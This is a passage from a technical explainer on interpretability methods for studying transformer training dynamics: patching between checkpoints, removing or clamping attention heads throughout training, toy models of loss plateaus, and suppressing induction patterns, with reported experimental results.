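Patching within one checkpoint shows what that model uses, but not which part of it improved during the transition. Either the routing head or the later layers that use its output could have been ready first. Combining activations from two checkpoints can test which was.

Zhou did this with language models before and after additional training. He ran the early layers of one model, passed the resulting residual stream to the late layers of either model, and measured the preference for the newer model's next token over the older model's. All four combinations of old and new layers give a measure of how much the changes depend on each other:

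interaction = (gain from new late layers after new early layers) − (gain from new late layers after old early layers)

Across five pairs of models trained to follow instructions, the new late layers raised the preference by 2.44 logits when they followed the new early layers, but by 0.76 when they followed the old ones. The difference between these gains, called the interaction, was 1.68, so the late layers' gain depended heavily on changes in the early layers. In a model trained further on mathematics, the corresponding gains on maths problems were 3.28 and 3.43, and the interaction was close to zero.

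For the selector task, the early part could be the first layer and the late part the other three. If the plateau model's first layer worked well with the finished model's later layers, the first layer would have been ready before the drop. If only the two finished parts worked together, they may have developed together, or the first layer may have changed how it represents the selector. The weight transplant by Gopalani and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Zhou checked for one kind of change in representation by fitting a rotation between the two models' activations, and the interaction changed little, from 1.609 to 1.615.

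Patching a head's output from one checkpoint into another needs an additional control, because the two models may represent the same input differently. Suppose that patching a head's output on (B, z′) from a later checkpoint into an earlier one running on (B, z) raises LD by 1.5. The control is to patch in the later checkpoint's output on the unchanged input (B, z). If that raises LD by 1.2, only 0.3 of the original increase comes from changing the selector and is evidence that the head carries it.

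Dalton included this control in a study of carries in addition. He took three checkpoints from different stages of a language model's later training and patched between the first and last of them. The pairs of problems differed in whether a chosen column received a carry, and he selected them so that only one digit of the answer should change. The measured effect was:

carry effect = m(opposite carry) − m(same input)

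Here m is the log-probability the model assigns to the new digit minus the log-probability it assigns to the original one. The first term uses activations from the problem with the opposite carry, and the second uses activations from the unchanged problem.

Dalton chose the layer and positions on 16 problems and tested them on 64 others. When the activations came from the same checkpoint, the carry effect was −0.006 nats for the earlier checkpoint and −0.016 for the later one. The patches never produced the complete answer for the opposite carry. On 15 naturally generated pairs, the effects on the digit were positive, between 0.21 and 0.38 nats at the main layer tested, but the effects on the complete answer were much smaller. Patching between checkpoints made little difference to these results.

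The experiment doesn't show that the model ignores the carry, because the carry may be spread over more layers and positions than the patches covered. But without the same-input control, an effect of switching checkpoints could easily have looked like an effect of the carry.

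## Removing or fixing a head throughout training

Suppose every test so far pointed to L0H3: ablating it in mid-transition returned the loss to the plateau, and patching its output switched the answer. This would show that the model routes the selector through L0H3 at that checkpoint. But the model might still have learned the task if L0H3 had been missing from the start, because another head could have routed the selector instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about induction heads. Ablating one in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

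Removing a head for the entire training run tests whether the model needs it to learn the task. Clamping holds part of the model at its final or ideal value while the rest learns, which tests whether learning that part was delaying the transition.

### Training with a single head

In the experiment that suggested a race between heads, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, and repeated this with a different head left on each time. All eight models reached the same near-perfect training accuracy as the full network, but their losses dropped later. Seven of them trained without Head 3, the strongest head in the full network, so the model doesn't need Head 3 to learn the task.

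Switching heads off after training can give a very different result from keeping them off throughout training. With Head 2 as the only active second-layer head, the trained network reached 75% accuracy, but a model trained with only that second-layer head active learned the task almost perfectly. The ablation after training measured how much Head 2 had learned alongside seven others, which is weak evidence of what it could have learned alone.

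The extra heads mostly made learning faster. When Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 with one other head, the loss curve was close to the full network's, whichever head they added. How quickly a head learns alone is only a rough guide to its role in the full network. For example, Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone.

### Why parts that learn together cause a plateau

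Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model that has to learn three lists of numbers, a, b and c. Its loss depends only on their products:

L = ½ Σ (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The starred values are the targets, and the sum runs over every combination of entries. In the simplest case, each list has one number and all the targets equal 1, so L = ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a speed of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that speed is about 0.01, because changing a has little effect on the loss until b and c have grown. b and c start equally slowly for the same reason.

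Clamping b and c at 1 raises the starting speed of a to 0.9. Solving the equations gives these times for the product to reach half its target:

| Still learning | Clamped at 1 | Time until abc = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | 0.6 |
| a and b | c | 2.3 |
| a, b and c | Nothing | 9.1 |

When only one part learns, the loss falls smoothly from the start, but when all three learn, it has fallen by only about 1% halfway through the wait. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three lists are zero is a saddle. Moving a short distance ε from it in the right direction lowers the loss in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² for two lists, so each additional part makes the plateau flatter.

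A test that needs less compute is to set b and c to 1 in each checkpoint of an ordinary run and record the loss. This doesn't isolate a, because a learned slowly while b and c were small. At time 4.6 in the ordinary run, a has grown only from 0.10 to 0.18, whereas it reaches 0.99 by then if b and c are held at 1 throughout training. The checkpoint test therefore still shows a plateau and a drop, even though a has no hidden parts. Singh and colleagues likewise found that perfecting attention at each checkpoint of their transformer gave sudden drops for every part they examined, and only clamping during training showed which parts learned smoothly.

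### Which parts of the induction circuit hold each other up

They applied clamping to a network whose only active second-layer head was Head 3. Here the first layer copies each image forward to its label, and the induction head matches the final image against those copies and copies the right label to the output. The researchers supplied ideal versions of these steps in different combinations:

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
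|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Copying that token, matching, copying to the output | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole job | Matching, copying to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Perfect attention to the right label | Copying to the output | Smooth fall |
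| Copying to the output | The first layer's job, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's job and copying to the output | Matching | Closer to a smooth fall |

Copying to the output behaves like a single factor in the toy model, since the loss falls smoothly once everything else is in place. First-layer copying and matching still produce a plateau together, so they must be at least two parts, which brings the total to three. Earlier work concentrated on first-layer copying and matching, and assumed that copying to the output was easy.

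The evidence that matching is a single part is weaker, because its curve was only closer to exponential. But the researchers could also check a prediction based on the division into parts. Training on more image classes delayed the drop, and clamping showed that the extra classes slowed matching but not copying to the output. Adding more possible labels also delayed the drop, but by slowing copying rather than matching.

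Singh and colleagues clamped activations and attention patterns rather than weights, because the effect of clamping weights depended on the initialization. When they froze the first layer's weights at their final values from an earlier run, the second layer learned much faster if both runs had started from the same initial weights than if they hadn't. A trained first layer writes its information in particular directions of the residual stream, and a second layer from another seed has to learn to read them.

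Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token hardly changed the timing of the transition, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely, probably because some of the other heads normally help copy labels.

### Retraining one type of component

Gopalani and colleagues used the weight-freezing method on their matrix-completion model. They reset one type of component to random values, froze everything else at its final values, and trained again. The loss plateaued and then dropped when they retrained either the attention layers or the positional embeddings, but there was no plateau when they retrained the MLP layers or the token embeddings.

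So the plateau in this task can't come only from dependencies between different types of component. Attention has a plateau of its own, perhaps because its heads and layers depend on each other as a, b and c do.

The result for the positional embeddings is harder to interpret. When they were retrained in an otherwise frozen, finished model, the loss dropped just before step 40,000, whereas it dropped at around step 15,000 when the whole model was trained from scratch. Using a finished model shouldn't make one component harder to learn unless freezing the rest interferes. The frozen attention layers were tuned to a particular set of positional embeddings, so the new ones may have had to become close to that set, while in normal training the embeddings and attention layers could adapt to each other.

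Gopalani and Hu ran the reverse test on their pair-sum task by freezing one type of component at its final values and retraining the others. Freezing the embeddings and the query and key weights fixes where the head attends, and the remaining layers then learned quickly, without a significant plateau. Freezing the MLP or the embeddings alone left the plateau in place. Attention is therefore the part that learns slowly in both of these tasks.

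They also multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant from a chosen training step onwards. Multiplying by 10 shortened the plateau, whether they began at step 0, 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 from the start lengthened it. Because the effect goes in both directions, this is strong evidence that attention affects the timing.

Multiplying some of the attention values by 10 changes where the head attends, but because the model has no softmax, it also makes the head's output larger and gives any change in the underlying weights ten times the effect on those values. Part of the speed-up could therefore come from what amounts to a higher learning rate for attention. Multiplying the attention on an equal number of wrong positions, or on all positions, would be a useful control.

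### Dating progress that ablation can't see

Ablation can't show whether a head is ready during the plateau, but in *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a method that can. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies to recall facts such as a person's birthplace. The loss stalled at the level a model would reach if it had learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals.

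They saved checkpoints of this model, then trained new models from scratch, replacing each new model's attention patterns throughout training with those from one checkpoint. If a new model learns faster with a later checkpoint's patterns than with an earlier one's, attention must have improved between the two checkpoints, regardless of how the loss changed. Most of the improvement came during the plateau. New models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau.

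Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. The model then attended mostly to words that give the type of fact, such as "was born in", and less to the person's name. That helps with guessing a common answer but hinders learning about individuals, so an early partial solution can delay the next one.

The experiment replaced every head's pattern at once, so it shows when attention as a whole progressed. Replacing one head's pattern at a time would extend the method to single heads but would require many more training runs.

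Frozen weights can also come from too late in training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on a task that requires copying a label from the context, and the loss stalled for a long time. They then trained a new model on this task with its second layer and output weights clamped to values from a model trained on a related task, in which the context contained the right label but no matching image. The new model learned to copy only when the clamped values came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training on the related task. A researcher who tried only the final weights would have wrongly concluded that the related task taught the second layer nothing useful for copying.

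### Why heads specialise in order

Experiments like these show that attention is slow to learn, but not why one head learns a pattern before another. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* offers an explanation for a task in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more strongly than others. With three heads and three groups, all the heads attended mainly to the strongest group at step 60. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

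Suppose the three groups contribute to the answer with strengths 4, 2 and 1. At the start, the heads are nearly identical, and each can reduce the error most by attending to the strongest group. All three do so, each supplying a third of that group's contribution, or 4/3. The remaining error comes from the other two groups, mostly the one with strength 2. If one head drifts slightly towards that group, the loss falls and the drift grows. The other two heads compensate by raising their contributions from 4/3 to 2 each.

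The paper proves versions of these steps for a simplified regression task, assuming that the groups' effects don't overlap and have different strengths. The theorem guarantees that heads that start close together stay close for a time that depends on the logarithm of their initial difference. Reducing the difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the guaranteed time. In an experiment with identical heads, the model learned the strongest pattern and then stopped, because nothing made one head leave before the others. When all the groups were equally strong, the model learned a random one first, then the other two together.

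On this account, the data determines the order in which the patterns are learned, and small random differences in the initial weights determine which head learns which pattern. If a researcher removed the head that would have left first, another near-identical head could presumably leave in its place. This fits the single-head runs of Singh and colleagues, and it suggests that few individual heads are indispensable for learning if the model has spare heads.

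### Suppressing a pattern wherever it appears

Since another head can take over, it often makes more sense to suppress a pattern of attention than a particular head. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) did this for grammar by adding a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. For each pair of words, the term uses the largest attention weight across all heads and layers, so the penalty still applies if the pattern moves to another head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* applies similar penalties to grammatical and induction-type attention in language models, but warns that suppressing the transition completely is difficult, if not impossible.

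Another option is to change the training data, as *Patterning* (2026) did for a small language model. Giving more weight to text containing induction patterns produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing those patterns prevented the induction circuit from forming.

The most detailed experiment of this kind tests the idea that the induction-head transition brings many context-based abilities with it. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way and another with the loss removed on tokens that an induction head could predict, which were 31.7% of the total. The second model's input still contained repeated text, but learning to copy it did not lower the loss.

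At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the altered model copied poorly because of which tokens were left out, not how many.

The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. With those cases excluded, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, although the altered one never went through the sudden transition.

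Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. The sudden jump in this measure seems to reflect mostly copying, since even the ordinary model showed no such jump on tokens that copying can't predict.

The suppression wasn't complete. One head in the altered model still put more than 80% of its attention, at some point, on the token an induction head would attend to, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model. So the experiment can't rule out that a little induction is enough for the other abilities. The main comparison also uses one seed, although two additional seeds showed similar trends.

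### What the model can work around

Removing a head, or freezing part of it, may block less than it seems to. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze every query and key weight at its random starting value. The models still solved tasks that require induction heads about as well as normal transformers, because training could change attention scores by changing the vectors in the residual stream. When the researchers froze the attention scores themselves, the models failed.

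Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, leaving the others free. The loss fell smoothly, almost as if they had supplied the right answer. The network had worked around the constraint by learning to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. When there are only two labels, a head that reliably attends to the wrong one carries as much information as a head that attends to the right one.

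A head can therefore be critical in mid-transition even if the model can learn the task without it. A head might also speed up the start of learning but have no function by the time it is ablated, in which case only a training run without the head would show that learning starts later.

Clamping has a different weakness. It gives the model information that it would otherwise have to find. If perfect attention to the selector removes the plateau, finding the selector was part of the delay. This doesn't show that the model normally finds it through the clamped head, or by attending in that way at all. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) gives a clear example of how much a clamp can supply. Its models normally learn a task in three phases, with a different circuit in each. With only the third circuit's connections kept from the start of training, the model went to 100% accuracy in a single step.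 So the model doesn't need to pass through the earlier phases, but finding out which connections to keep required training a full model first.

Freezing also removes interactions between parts that change together. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* notes that training its model one block at a time would hide how heads compete and then accommodate each other.

### When a full training run is worth it

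Training with a head removed or fixed takes little compute for small models. Singh and colleagues needed about seven minutes per run on a 2018 laptop, so eight single-head runs would take roughly an hour. They estimate that each clamped training iteration takes about three times as much compute as evaluating a checkpoint, though clamped runs often finish sooner because the drop comes earlier.

The number of seeds is usually the larger problem, because waiting times vary so much. If their standard deviation is again 40% of the mean, it takes about 63 runs with the head and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that removing the head delays the drop by a fifth. A handful of each is enough to detect a doubling of the waiting time. Using the same initial weights and data order with and without the head should reduce these numbers, as long as the paired runs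 stay similar.

Starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute and answers a narrower question. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) took language models with 124 million parameters halfway through training, gave 36 heads attention patterns that ignore the input, and continued training with those patterns either frozen or still learning. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, differed by about 0.01% between the two, so it hardly mattered whether the patterns kept changing after they were set. The experiment used heads that these patterns could imitate well, so a head that finds a selector might behave very differently.

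Checkpoint ablations and patching are the right tools for testing whether the model uses a head. Retraining is worth the extra compute when the claim is about learning, for instance that a head's formation triggers the drop, or that the plateau lasts until the model learns to route. Sahasrabudhe makes this kind of claim about a selector-routing head that forms during the plateau and precedes the drop.

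Two experiments would test this. The simpler one is to train the model without L0H3, starting from the same weights. If the drop comes at about the usual time and another head ends up carrying the selector, L0H3 was just the first head to take on that role.

The other is to clamp a first-layer head so that, wherever the model predicts a character of the target, the head attends only to the selector. Sahasrabudhe also trained models with one-character selectors, which would suit this test best because a single head attending equally to two characters could blur their order. If the plateau disappeared, the delay came from learning to find the selector. If the plateau stayed as long as before, the delay was probably in learning to combine the selector with the base string, and having a head find the selector early would not be enough to start the drop. Repeating the clamp on L0H0 would show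 whether it matters which head attends to the selector.
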